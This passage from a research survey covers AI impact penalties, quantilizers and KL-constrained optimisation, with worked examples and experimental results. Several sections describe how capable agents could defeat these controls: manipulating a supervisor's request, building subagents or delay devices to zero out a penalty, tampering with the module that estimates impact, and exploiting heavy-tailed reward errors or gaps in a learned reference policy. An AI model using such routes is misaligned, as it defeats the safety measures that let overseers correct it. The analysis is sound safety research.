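new λ = λ + η · (loss − α)

Here α is the target rate of harm and η sets the size of the adjustment. If both are 0.1, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so λ has no net change if one action in every ten is harmful. The update rule comes from conformal decision theory, a method for controlling the long-run error rate of a decision rule without assuming anything about how situations arise.

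Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average loss = α + (final λ − starting λ) / (η · T)

The average can therefore stay above the target only if λ keeps growing. Overman and Bayati show that it can't. Above some strength λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the system always picks the default and causes no harm. λ then falls. If the starting value λ₀ is no more than λ̄ + η, it follows that

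average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

Suppose λ̄ is 2, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1. The average loss can then exceed the target by at most 0.21 after 100 steps and at most 0.021 after 1,000. This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it is weak over short runs.

The proof also assumes that the default is always harmless, that the system receives the exact loss after each step, and that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the default. A limited delay in reporting losses and random noise that averages out to zero each add an error that shrinks over time, but a judge that consistently overlooks some kinds of harm can leave a permanent error.

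The assumption about overseers matters because an action that they all score the same as the default receives no penalty at any λ. If that action is harmful but looks useful, the system can keep choosing it, while λ rises and blocks harmless actions that the overseers can distinguish from the default. A slight difference in scores may not be enough in practice either, because a small penalty may need a large λ to prevent harm. If the most useful action beats the default by 1, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least 0.5, then λ = 2 prevents all harm. If the smallest penalty for a harmful action is 0.05, preventing all harm may require λ = 20.

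Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the moves, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each responsible for one concern, such as honesty or fairness. Each game lasted 100 steps, and the table gives averages over ten runs:

| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
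|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The 15 per cent target did not reduce reward in the first game, but it reduced it by about a fifth in the second. Sonnet 4.5 was also used to label violations, and the default was the action with the fewest labelled violations. The table therefore shows that the system can control the rate of violations as labelled by a model, which may differ from the true rate.

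In a test on 300 software problems, a coding model offered three fixes for each problem, and ten weaker models reviewed them. In about half the cases, the most thorough fix contained a deliberate flaw. With the target for accepting flawed fixes set at 5 per cent, the system accepted them in 5.0 per cent of cases and solved 14.3 per cent of the problems. Always taking the most basic fix solved 12.0 per cent. Always taking the most thorough one solved 29.0 per cent but accepted flawed fixes in 55.0 per cent of cases. Meeting the target therefore meant losing most of the benefit of the more thorough fixes.

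Overman and Bayati compared their adjustable method with AUP at a fixed λ in a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without harming wildlife. Animals were common in summer and rare in winter. About 23 per cent of steps were harmful under both methods, but the adjustable one earned 70 points and the fixed one 62. In one sample trip of 70 steps, the agent with the fixed λ waited 33 steps in a row in winter, when there was little to avoid.

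| Season | Animals harmed: fixed λ | Animals harmed: adjustable λ |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 88 | 61 |
| Winter | 19 | 55 |

Over both trips, the adjustable agent harmed slightly more animals, 116 compared with 107. The loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, not how many, so the adjustments did not target the total. The method also suits frequent, minor harms better than rare disasters. A target of 5 per cent permits about 50 violations in 1,000 steps, and one of them could be catastrophic. Overman and Bayati recommend monitoring individual actions separately for that risk.

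### How to test a penalty

A designer can combine these methods into one procedure:

1. Measure the reward and side effects of an agent with no penalty and of one that does nothing. These give the two ends of the scale.
2. Choose a side-effect score before training starts, and keep it out of the penalty.
3. In a simulator, lower λ from a value at which the agent is idle. When the agent first acts, try several values between that λ and the previous one.
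4. Plot reward and side effects together for each λ, using several random seeds and levels that the agent has not seen.
5. Test whether the agent has preserved the ability to do other jobs. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli let an agent act for ten steps and then reveal a reward it has never seen. They add what it has already earned under that reward to the most it could still earn, and repeat this for many rewards.
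6. Move to environments that increasingly resemble the real one. For an AI that trades shares, Lindner and colleagues suggest running it on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs.
7. Repeat the search whenever the task, the scale of the reward or the deviation measure changes.

An algorithm that adjusts λ during training has settings that need testing too. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a high starting value for λ makes early exploration safer but can prevent the agent from completing the task, while a low one delays the search for safe behaviour. Changing λ too quickly makes it oscillate, and changing it too slowly lengthens training.

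| What the tests show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agent stands still or runs out of time on tasks that the unpenalised agent finishes | λ is too high |
| Reward and side effects are both close to those of the unpenalised agent | λ is too low |
| The agent goes from idle to harmful, even with very small reductions in λ | There is no safe range for this measure and task |
| Reward falls as λ rises, but side effects do not | The baseline or deviation measure is unsuitable |
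| λ keeps rising during operation, but violations continue | The overseers cannot distinguish the harmful actions from the default |

An agent that runs out of time may be incompetent rather than too cautious. Wainwright and Eckersley's agents often reached the 1,000-step limit, and episode length alone could not show why. The designer can check by retraining the agent with a lower λ. If it still fails to finish with no penalty, the penalty is not the cause.

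## How impact penalties fail with more capable agents

Most of the agents in these tests acted in small grids, where they could not forecast the weather, build machines or persuade people. An agent with those abilities may find ways around a penalty that worked well in the grids.

### When every action counts as a large change

A penalty affects an agent's choices only if it is higher for some actions than for others. Suppose the deviation measure gives the same value, D, to every action except the no-op, so that each such action a scores R(a) − λD. Subtracting λD from each of these scores doesn't change which of these actions scores highest, so the agent either does nothing or does what it would have done without a penalty. The penalty has saturated, and no value of λ will make the agent choose a moderate plan.

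Filan (2019), in *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods*, describes an AI that has to cool a data centre. It can do this normally, or more efficiently by starting a new ice age. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, either plan eventually changes where almost every air molecule ends up. Suppose normal cooling earns a reward of 10, the ice age earns 11, and both have a deviation of 100. The AI then starts the ice age if the penalty weight λ is below 0.11 and does nothing if λ is higher.

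People's lives are also sensitive to small disturbances. Filan noted, in an answer to Turner's LessWrong question *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures?* (2019), that the heat from a computer alters later weather. People then do things at different times, meet different partners and have different children.

This matters less if only unusual actions have chaotic effects. Lindner and colleagues point out that a heavy penalty for firing a weapon hardly affects an agent's normal work, whereas a heavy penalty for moving stops that work.

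One fix is to measure coarser features, such as the average motion of the air in each region. That would distinguish an ice age from an ordinary winter. But in another of Filan's cases, almost any action moves hurricanes around without changing their number. The AI could steer them towards industrial countries, whose emissions would then fall, and the worldwide number of hurricanes would stay the same.

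Measuring only large objects does not solve the problem either. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realises it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Designers could instead limit what the agent perceives, but Krakovna warned that this might also hide important things, such as poisonous gas in a room.

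Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities, described earlier, is more promising. A footstep is about as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one, so it barely changes the odds, whereas deliberate steering changes them a lot. Filan disagrees with their view that it is acceptable for an AI to tip a close election by making breakfast. An agent that can affect many closely balanced outcomes could have too much influence over important features of the world.

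Krakovna worried that an agent with no penalty for butterfly effects might cause them on purpose. A penalty based on predicted effects should prevent this only if the agent calculates the penalty with predictions as good as those it uses for planning.

### Holding the world still

Once an agent has collected its task reward, the penalty is the only part of its score it can still improve. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty is lowest when everything is as it was at the start. A weak robot can do little to lower it except put chairs back where they were. A much stronger one could lock doors, stop machines and hold people in place to prevent further change.

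An inaction baseline would instead give the agent a reason to keep the world on the course it would have taken without the agent. That could require more control than the original task. Suppose each job disturbs the weather and adds 10 to the penalty. Building a weather-control system would add 50 once and prevent all later disturbances. An agent that expects to do more than five jobs can reduce its total penalty by building the system.

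The agent may also try to control its supervisor. In Filan's example, an AI works out that it will probably be told to start an ice age the next day. That evening, it could manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. This behaviour would also prevent a trusted operator from using the AI for a large project that everyone had agreed on, though some people might welcome it if the AI belonged to a reckless user.

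The stepwise inaction baseline removes much of this incentive, because an agent that does nothing has no penalty to reduce. Filan originally thought that every published method would fail the supervisor test in its default form. When a reader suggested that methods with a stepwise baseline would pass, Filan objected but then withdrew the objection, because these methods often compare two futures in which the agent is inactive after the current step. Tomorrow's ice age occurs in neither future, so the agent gains nothing by preventing the request. However, giving inaction no penalty makes it easier for an agent to avoid the penalty by delegating.

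### Building a helper

A subagent can help an agent avoid an impact penalty, because attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures only what the agent itself could achieve. Coding agents already delegate work routinely. The programmer Simon Willison describes one that writes instructions for a subagent and pauses while the subagent explores the code.

Armstrong (2020), in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, shows this with a robot that must press a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain special squares, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on. The only auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that the robot can't reach without teleporting, so the value of this reward rises as the robot gets closer to gaining that power.

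At the start, the robot is two moves from a special square and therefore three turns from the red button. If γ is 0.9, the auxiliary value is 0.9³, or 0.73. If the robot moved one step closer, the value would rise to 0.81, and the robot would receive a penalty of 0.08. With a large enough λ, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest special square.

But the robot can build a helper from parts lying nearby. The robot stays two moves from a special square throughout, so its auxiliary value doesn't change. The robot then does nothing for ever, which carries no penalty under the stepwise baseline. The helper walks to a special square and teleports to the blue button. This plan is better whenever building the helper takes at least three fewer turns than walking.

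The helper's existence need not change the auxiliary value either. In a longer post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020), the robot programs its helper to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. The auxiliary value is calculated as if the robot will set off for the red button immediately, and a helper that stands idle for two turns makes no difference to that journey. More generally, the robot can program a helper to keep the auxiliary value constant if the robot pursues the auxiliary reward, and to act freely otherwise. The penalty is calculated as if the robot will pursue that reward, but the robot never does, so the helper acts freely.

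An inaction baseline gives more protection, depending on what the penalty measures. In another of Armstrong's grids, the robot starts eight squares from the red button and receives a penalty for getting closer. It must therefore take a long route to the blue button, but its helper can use a short corridor that passes near the red one. To use the helper without incurring the penalty, the robot has to give up control of it. If the helper would obey a shout of "go south!", the robot could in effect press the red button itself, and the penalty would apply.

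A penalty for losing abilities is harder to avoid. If the robot gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button and receives a penalty at once. Armstrong's results for the different penalties are:

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the state of the world | A helper defeats it | It holds |
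| Losses in the agent's abilities | A helper defeats it | It holds |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | A helper defeats it | A helper mostly defeats it |

Naiff and Goel add that a powerful enough agent can do great damage without losing any options. An agent that could rebuild any vase in a moment would lose almost no options by smashing them all.

To include the helper's abilities in the penalty, a designer would first have to define a helper. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling past the red button could do the same job as a simple robot with a fixed program, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. The agent doesn't need a helper if it can disable its own ability to turn, because it can then walk straight past the red button without ever becoming able to press it.

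Turner suggested another repair in a later review of *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the post that introduced AUP. It would penalise the agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal, rather than auxiliary goals, so the agent could not avoid the penalty by giving up the ability to do something it didn't care about.

A comment on the 2018 post describes a device that could defeat this version too. Suppose the agent can seize control of the world in 100 steps. Normally, each step of work brings that moment closer than pausing (a no-op) would, so the agent receives a penalty. To avoid this, the agent builds a device that will delay it by one step if it works for 100 steps without a pause. If it pauses, it loses a step anyway and the device does nothing. Whether the agent works or pauses on any step, it can take control after 101 steps at the earliest. Working and pausing therefore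 have the same value at every step, so the penalty is always zero.

In the comments on Armstrong's teleporting example, Turner called this kind of mismatch between measured and actual power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement".

### Sharing a job

Two agents can also cause each other's impact to be calculated as zero. Suppose they have to dig 1,000 tonnes of earth, and each will do the whole job if the other stops. Each digs 500 tonnes. Each agent calculates that without it, the other would have dug all 1,000 tonnes. Each therefore counts its own impact as zero, although together they have dug 1,000 tonnes.

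Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and output. If each digger calculates its impact as if the other were switched off, it has to count the entire hole.

They also use this assumption to get useful work from low-impact AIs. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. One AI, Alice, calculates the laser's x-coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the y-coordinate. Each assumes that the other is off, in which case the laser will miss. Neither answer seems to have much impact, but together they save the planet. (The method breaks down if the AIs are robots that can see each other working.)

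What an agent counts as its own impact therefore depends on both the job and the assumption:

| Job | Impact if the other is assumed to be on | Impact if the other is assumed to be off |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent can do it alone | None | All of it |
| It needs both agents | All of it | None |

Two halves of a harmful plan could escape the penalty in the same way as the coordinates. An agent could prevent this by calculating its impact with the other agent on and with it off, then using the larger figure. But with ten other agents, it would have to consider 1,024 combinations of on and off. The designer would also have to know which agents to include, and one of them could be a backup that the first agent built for itself.

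### Toxic waste and pink cars

These failures all involve measuring the amount of change wrongly, but even a correct measurement may not show whether a change is bad. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, the AI favours the toxic reaction because it produces less waste. If that reaction leaves 10 kilograms of waste and the harmless one leaves 30 for the same amount of product, a penalty of λ per kilogram gives the toxic reaction an advantage of 20λ, so raising the penalty makes the problem worse. The same kind of penalty would discourage the AI from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it could do so at no cost.

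Whether a change matters can depend entirely on what people want. On AXRP, Krakovna described a robot that might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not mind if the water is ordinary, but if it is special in some way, its owner has lost something, even though the robot moves the same way in both cases.

A related problem arises in Filan's version of Yudkowsky's pink car example. The owner sees the newly painted car and posts about it online, which changes many computers and memories in ways that are hard to reverse. If the penalty covers all of this, the AI has a reason to trick the owner into not noticing the colour. A designer could exempt everything that follows from the car being pink, but if the AI used paint made of self-copying machines, the exemption would also cover their spread.

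One possible rule exempts only consequences that most ways of doing the job share. Almost any way of painting a car leads its owner to notice, and very few release self-copying machines. This rule doesn't refer directly to human values, but the designer still has to decide how to count the different ways of painting a car. The rule can also exempt harms that people would want the AI to prevent, such as a release of radiation if most ways of shutting down a nuclear plant cause one.

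### Measuring impact without human values

In 2018 Turner argued that an impact measure could be independent of human values if it was based on the ability to achieve goals. Painting a few cars leaves an agent able to do almost everything it could before, whereas filling the universe with pink cars uses up the materials for anything else. Turner later added that an agent without an actively malicious goal seems to have a reason to hurt people only if doing so makes it more able to achieve its goal. A designer could remove that reason without knowing what people value.

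Krakovna and Filan doubted that such a measure would work outside simple environments. In a large world, random auxiliary rewards depend on irrelevant details, and Krakovna expected those details to dominate. Filan thought a workable measure would need to describe the world in nearly the same terms people use to judge it. Designers who managed that could probably teach the AI human values directly and would no longer need an impact measure.

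Turner's argument is mainly about preventing catastrophes and doesn't resolve the chemical plant case. AUP measures what the agent can do, and an AI that doesn't breathe may lose very few abilities when the air becomes toxic. An impact measure that doesn't account for human values might therefore stop an agent from seizing power but still let it poison a town.

A measure that uses some information about values could still be easier to build than a complete account of them. Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a major event. If two people disagree about the size of an action's impact, a cautious designer can use the larger estimate. A rough measure may also be enough, because overestimating an impact usually only reduces performance somewhat, and the measure has to be accurate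 only for the mild actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, the Moon's disappearance would be a useful sign of trouble even if nobody cared about the Moon for its own sake.

Krakovna also thinks an impact measure should be judged by whether it is easier to build than a full account of human values. She cited the method described earlier, which infers preferences from the state of a room, as one that plausibly passes this test.

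### Why a penalty can pass its tests and fail later

A more capable agent may calculate a different penalty for the same action. Suppose the deviation measure is the share of known features that an action changes. A weak agent's model contains 1,000 features, of which a footstep changes two and a hurricane changes 800. A stronger agent's model contains billions of features, including the positions of air molecules, and nearly all of them eventually change in either case:

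| Agent | Footstep | Hurricane | λ needed to outweigh 1 extra point of reward for the hurricane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.002 | 0.8 | About 1.3 |
| Strong | 0.9990 | 0.9995 | 2,000 |

In tests on the weak agent, λ = 2 works well, but at that value the strong agent causes the hurricane. If the designer raises λ above 2,000, the strong agent loses almost 2,000 points for a single footstep, so it never moves.

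Greater capability also gives the agent more plans to choose from. A grid robot that can't design a helper will pass any test for delegation. Once an agent can design one, its search for good ways to do the task will also find gaps in the penalty, a problem known as the nearest unblocked strategy. The SafeLife results partly support Turner's argument that simple measures scale well to complex environments, but the agents in those experiments were not capable enough to design the kind of helpers Armstrong describes.

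The agent may be able to change how its impact is calculated. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI estimates its impact with its own probability module. If the penalty refers to "the output of that box over there", the AI could alter the box. An AI that aims to have little impact should also aim to keep the impact of its future versions low, but they do not find this argument fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel think an agent has an especially strong incentive to tamper with its world model, because it can pursue its task more freely if the model predicts a low impact.

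Armstrong and Levinstein recommend testing penalties in simple simulated worlds where the agent's model is imperfect and improves over time. A designer could then check whether an action that counted as mild still does after the model improves. Such tests could detect saturation before deployment, but would not reveal every plan that a stronger agent might find. Armstrong and Levinstein also caution that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of more problems, which may be before it is safe.

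### Whether a low-impact agent would be useful

Rohin Shah, who led the work on inferring preferences from a room, expects a strong trade-off between making an agent useful and making its impact penalty both independent of human values and able to prevent every catastrophe. A comment on Turner's 2018 post gives an extreme example. Rewards in that version of AUP lie between 0 and 1, so a constant penalty of 1.01 would outweigh any reward the agent could gain. The agent would be useless, but the penalty would meet almost all of Turner's criteria for a good impact measure.

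In answer to Turner's question, the computer scientist Wei Dai argued that AUP aims to prevent only catastrophic side effects. If so, an AI that is safe only because of AUP could still do lesser damage while inventing a better gadget or helping someone's career. Dai thought people should use such an AI only to reduce the risk of a much greater disaster, because that benefit would justify the lesser damage.

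Even an effective penalty helps only if developers use it. Turner lists the extra computing, programming and training time that a penalty requires among his reasons for pessimism. Competition would encourage developers to save that time. If powerful AI were widely available and nobody knew how to give it the right goals, the first developer to weaken the penalty too far or remove it could undo everyone else's caution.

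Turner also quotes an objection from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who doubts that a sudden, accidental large impact is the main danger. Christiano expects AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people depend on AI and no longer understand what is happening. People would then want AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage new technology, all of which involve large changes. Christiano thinks low impact would be the right aim if developers could transform the world but had all agreed not to, a situation he considers unlikely.

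In *Four Ways an Impact Measure Could Help Alignment*, Barnett (2019) replies that critics may be faulting impact measures for failing at something they were never meant to do. On AXRP, Krakovna called the aim "minimalistic value alignment", meaning that even if an agent doesn't do exactly what people want, it can at least avoid turning everything into paperclips. In his thesis, Turner likewise asks whether people can build smart agents with limited impact before fully solving the problem of giving AI the right goals. On this view, the penalty has to ensure that people can still correct the agent after they discover a mistake, but it doesn't have to make the agent do anything important.

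This defence is strongest when mistakes are easy to recognise, as with the factory robot that was given the wrong reward. It is weaker in Christiano's scenario, where people may not know which changes were mistakes or may feel unable to stop. If nobody is likely to step in, there is little reason to preserve the agent's abilities, as in the model by Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli.

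## Limiting how hard the agent optimises

An impact penalty changes the reward, and a capable agent can search the new one for gaps. A designer can instead leave the proxy reward unchanged and limit how hard the agent optimises it. Most methods of this kind start from a reference policy, a trusted way of behaving such as imitating people, and restrict how far the agent can depart from it.

### Quantilizers

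Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. It starts from a reference policy, which is a probability distribution over plans, based for example on how likely a person would be to follow each one. It ranks the plans by expected proxy reward and keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only plans the reference policy might follow.

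Let π₀(a) be the probability of plan a under the reference policy. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. It never chooses the others. Its probability of choosing plan a, Q(a), therefore satisfies

Q(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

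Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy, even if the designer doesn't know which plans are harmful. If a trusted person would follow a catastrophic plan one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 follows it at most one time in 10,000.

According to MIRI's *New paper*, a 2015 summary of Taylor's work, quantilization is also optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. An agent that chose some plan more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does would break the limit if that plan were the only harmful one. To stay within the limit whatever harm each plan might do, an agent must therefore choose every plan at most 1/q times as often as the reference policy does, and the quantilizer gets as much proxy reward as that cap allows.

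The cap also applies to building other agents. A satisficer might build a maximiser, but a quantilizer will rarely do so if the reference policy rarely would. Helper agents defeat many impact penalties, but they are a problem for a quantilizer only if the reference policy is fairly likely to build them.

### Small risks that add up

The limit applies to each choice separately. At a risk of one in 10,000 per choice, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 independent choices is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

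Garrett Baker made a similar objection in a comment on Henage's proposal for a lazy AI. Suppose a bomb takes ten steps to build, and the agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking the next step each time it acts. It will finish the bomb after 10,000 actions on average.

Choosing a whole sequence of actions at once reduces this risk. Suppose a person would take each dangerous step with a probability of 0.1 per cent, independently of the others, so the chance of ten in a row is 10⁻³⁰. An agent that quantilizes each step at q = 0.01 could raise the chance of each step to 10 per cent, and the chance of all ten to 10⁻¹⁰. If it quantilizes the whole sequence instead, the chance of all ten is at most 10⁻²⁸. But the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, which makes them much harder to search.

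Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to get the same protection for a single choice. If an agent draws 100 plans from the reference policy and takes the best, it is at most 100 times as likely to follow any particular plan as the reference policy is. Training a network to behave like a quantilizer is harder. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI called this an open problem.

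### Quantilizers in practice

The limit is also of little use if ordinary behaviour has very high stakes. Suppose a trusted person's plans do 500 units of harm on average but bring 500 units of hidden benefit. At q = 0.01, the limit allows 50,000 units of harm, and the benefits may not grow with it.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an agent's performance into the proxy reward U and a hidden part I that the designer left out. If I is never positive and people demonstrating the task lose at most k to it on average, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.1, the hidden part lowers expected performance by at most 1. If I has a lower limit but no upper limit, either pure imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee than quantilization. If I has neither limit,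 only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxy rewards. In one, a car had to get out of a valley, but the proxy reward was for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey trained networks to imitate the best-scoring fraction of 901, 3,835 and 380 human games respectively.

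The quantilizers outperformed the full optimisers on all three tasks. The optimised car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the optimised robot leaned forward and fell over. Compared with imitating all the human games, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, so the guarantee did not predict where quantilization would help most.

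### Charging for unlikely plans

Developers of language models usually rely on a penalty instead of a cap. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and the reference policy π₀, which is often the model before reinforcement learning:

D_KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π₀(x))

The sum runs over all plans or answers x. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical and grows as π favours plans that π₀ makes unlikely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The agent maximises

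E[U(x)] − (1/β) · D_KL(π‖π₀)

where β is the pressure to optimise. (Many papers write β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse of β here.)

To find the best policy, let Z be the sum of π₀(x) · exp(βU(x)) over all plans, and define

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(βU(x)) / Z

Taking logarithms gives U(x) = (1/β) · [log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + log Z]. Substituting this into the agent's objective turns it into

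(1/β) · [log Z − D_KL(π‖π*)]

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this result as a belief update, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as evidence.

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the same result to compare two outputs. In the notation used here, their relative probability is

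π*(x₁) / π*(x₂) = (π₀(x₁) / π₀(x₂)) · exp(β · (U(x₁) − U(x₂)))

A plan must therefore make up for its rarity with extra reward. Suppose one plan scores 1 more than all the others, which score the same. If its original probability is 0.001, the others start with a 999-to-1 advantage, and the plan overtakes them once exp(β) exceeds 999, at a β of about 6.9. A plan with a probability of one in a million needs about 13.8:

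| β | Final probability if originally 1 in 1,000 | Final probability if originally 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 14 | 99.9% | 55% |

The penalty works well against rare plans with small benefits. If the plan to build the cauldron workforce has an original probability of 0.001 and gains only 0.0009, β would have to exceed about 7,700 before the agent favoured that plan.

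This limits complexity only in the sense of information. Committing to a single plan x incurs a penalty of log(1/π₀(x)) nats, which measures how surprising the plan would be under the reference policy. A plan with 20 unusual choices, each with a probability of one in ten, incurs a penalty of 46 nats, while a plan with 1,000 routine steps, each with a probability of 99.9 per cent, incurs a penalty of only 1. A one-line command that erases a company's records incurs a large penalty if a trusted person would type it only one time in a million.

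A KL limit protects less against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from its reference policy. It can raise the probability of the one-in-a-million catastrophe to at most 0.01 per cent, whereas an agent under a KL limit of 4.6 nats could raise it to about 38 per cent if the catastrophe earned enough proxy reward. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of π(x)/π₀(x), so a huge increase in the probability of one plan can still fit within the limit.

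### Rewards with extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. An agent can then get an enormous average proxy reward by seeking an extreme value on rare occasions and otherwise behaving normally.

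Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². An agent that raises this probability to 10/t adds at least about 10 to its average reward. The table shows the cost in KL divergence and in chi-squared divergence (χ²), which averages π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 over the agent's choices:

| t | Original probability | Agent's probability | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
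|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 | About 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | 0.00015 | About 100 |

The larger the errors an agent can find in the proxy reward, the less it has to change its behaviour to gain the same amount of proxy reward. If the extreme rewards are all errors, the agent gets a high proxy reward, but its true performance is hardly better than the reference policy's.

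If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the errors are probably not independent of the true reward.

They proved similar results for an agent that picks at random from everything scoring above a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually leaves the true reward no better than average, so a very selective quantilizer can stay within its limit on harm and still be useless.

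The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly looked light-tailed. They examined the scores of 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 texts written by a language model, then searched for text with an unusually high score. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text they found 1 per cent of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02 and its divergence would be 13 nats. They also think training is more likely to increase both reward and divergence than to find the strategy of rare, extreme rewards. But many quantities in the world are heavy-tailed, so future rewards may be too.

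A stronger penalty can close this gap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, studied Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. At order 1 it equals KL divergence, and at order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). At infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio π(x)/π₀(x), and a quantilizer keeps that ratio at or below 1/q. They proved that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 limits the expected reward. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy reward closer to a more reliable reward, compared with KL.

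### When the reference policy is only a guess

A language model's reference policy is normally trained on examples to imitate people, and it may give some probability to things those people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can exploit this even if its KL divergence from the reference policy is small.

The argument uses an idealised imitator that combines every computable explanation of people's behaviour, giving more weight to shorter ones. Suppose one explanation is that people will keep behaving as they always have, and another is that they will do so until some unprecedented event, then pursue maximum reward. The two fit the data equally well because the event has never happened. If the second explanation is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent that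 waits for the event can then get near-maximal reward for as long as it runs, while its total divergence from the imitator is at most about 14 nats.

More training data hardly helps. It rules out events that have already happened, but there are always other simple events that haven't. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

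The researchers tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral, which served as the reference policy and also played a student. The agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the agent used most of it early on to establish a pattern of silence on both sides. Once the transcript contained a few silences, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern used little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same pattern with moderate success.

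Another model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better |
|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat agent | Original model, 84.7% |
| Original model against 20-nat agent | Original model, 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% |

Ten nats correspond to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real conversation in 22,000 would contain a teacher who kept responding to a student with silence. The agent had therefore probably moved further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. The effect did not weaken in longer conversations, so Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers limit the divergence of a whole conversation and not just the average per word. The experiment shows an agent using a small divergence budget to establish a simple pattern that people would not follow, though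 it does not show one waiting for an unprecedented event.

Quantilizers have the same weakness if they use a learned reference policy. If people would never follow a catastrophic plan but a policy trained to imitate them gives it a probability of one in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could follow it 10 per cent of the time.

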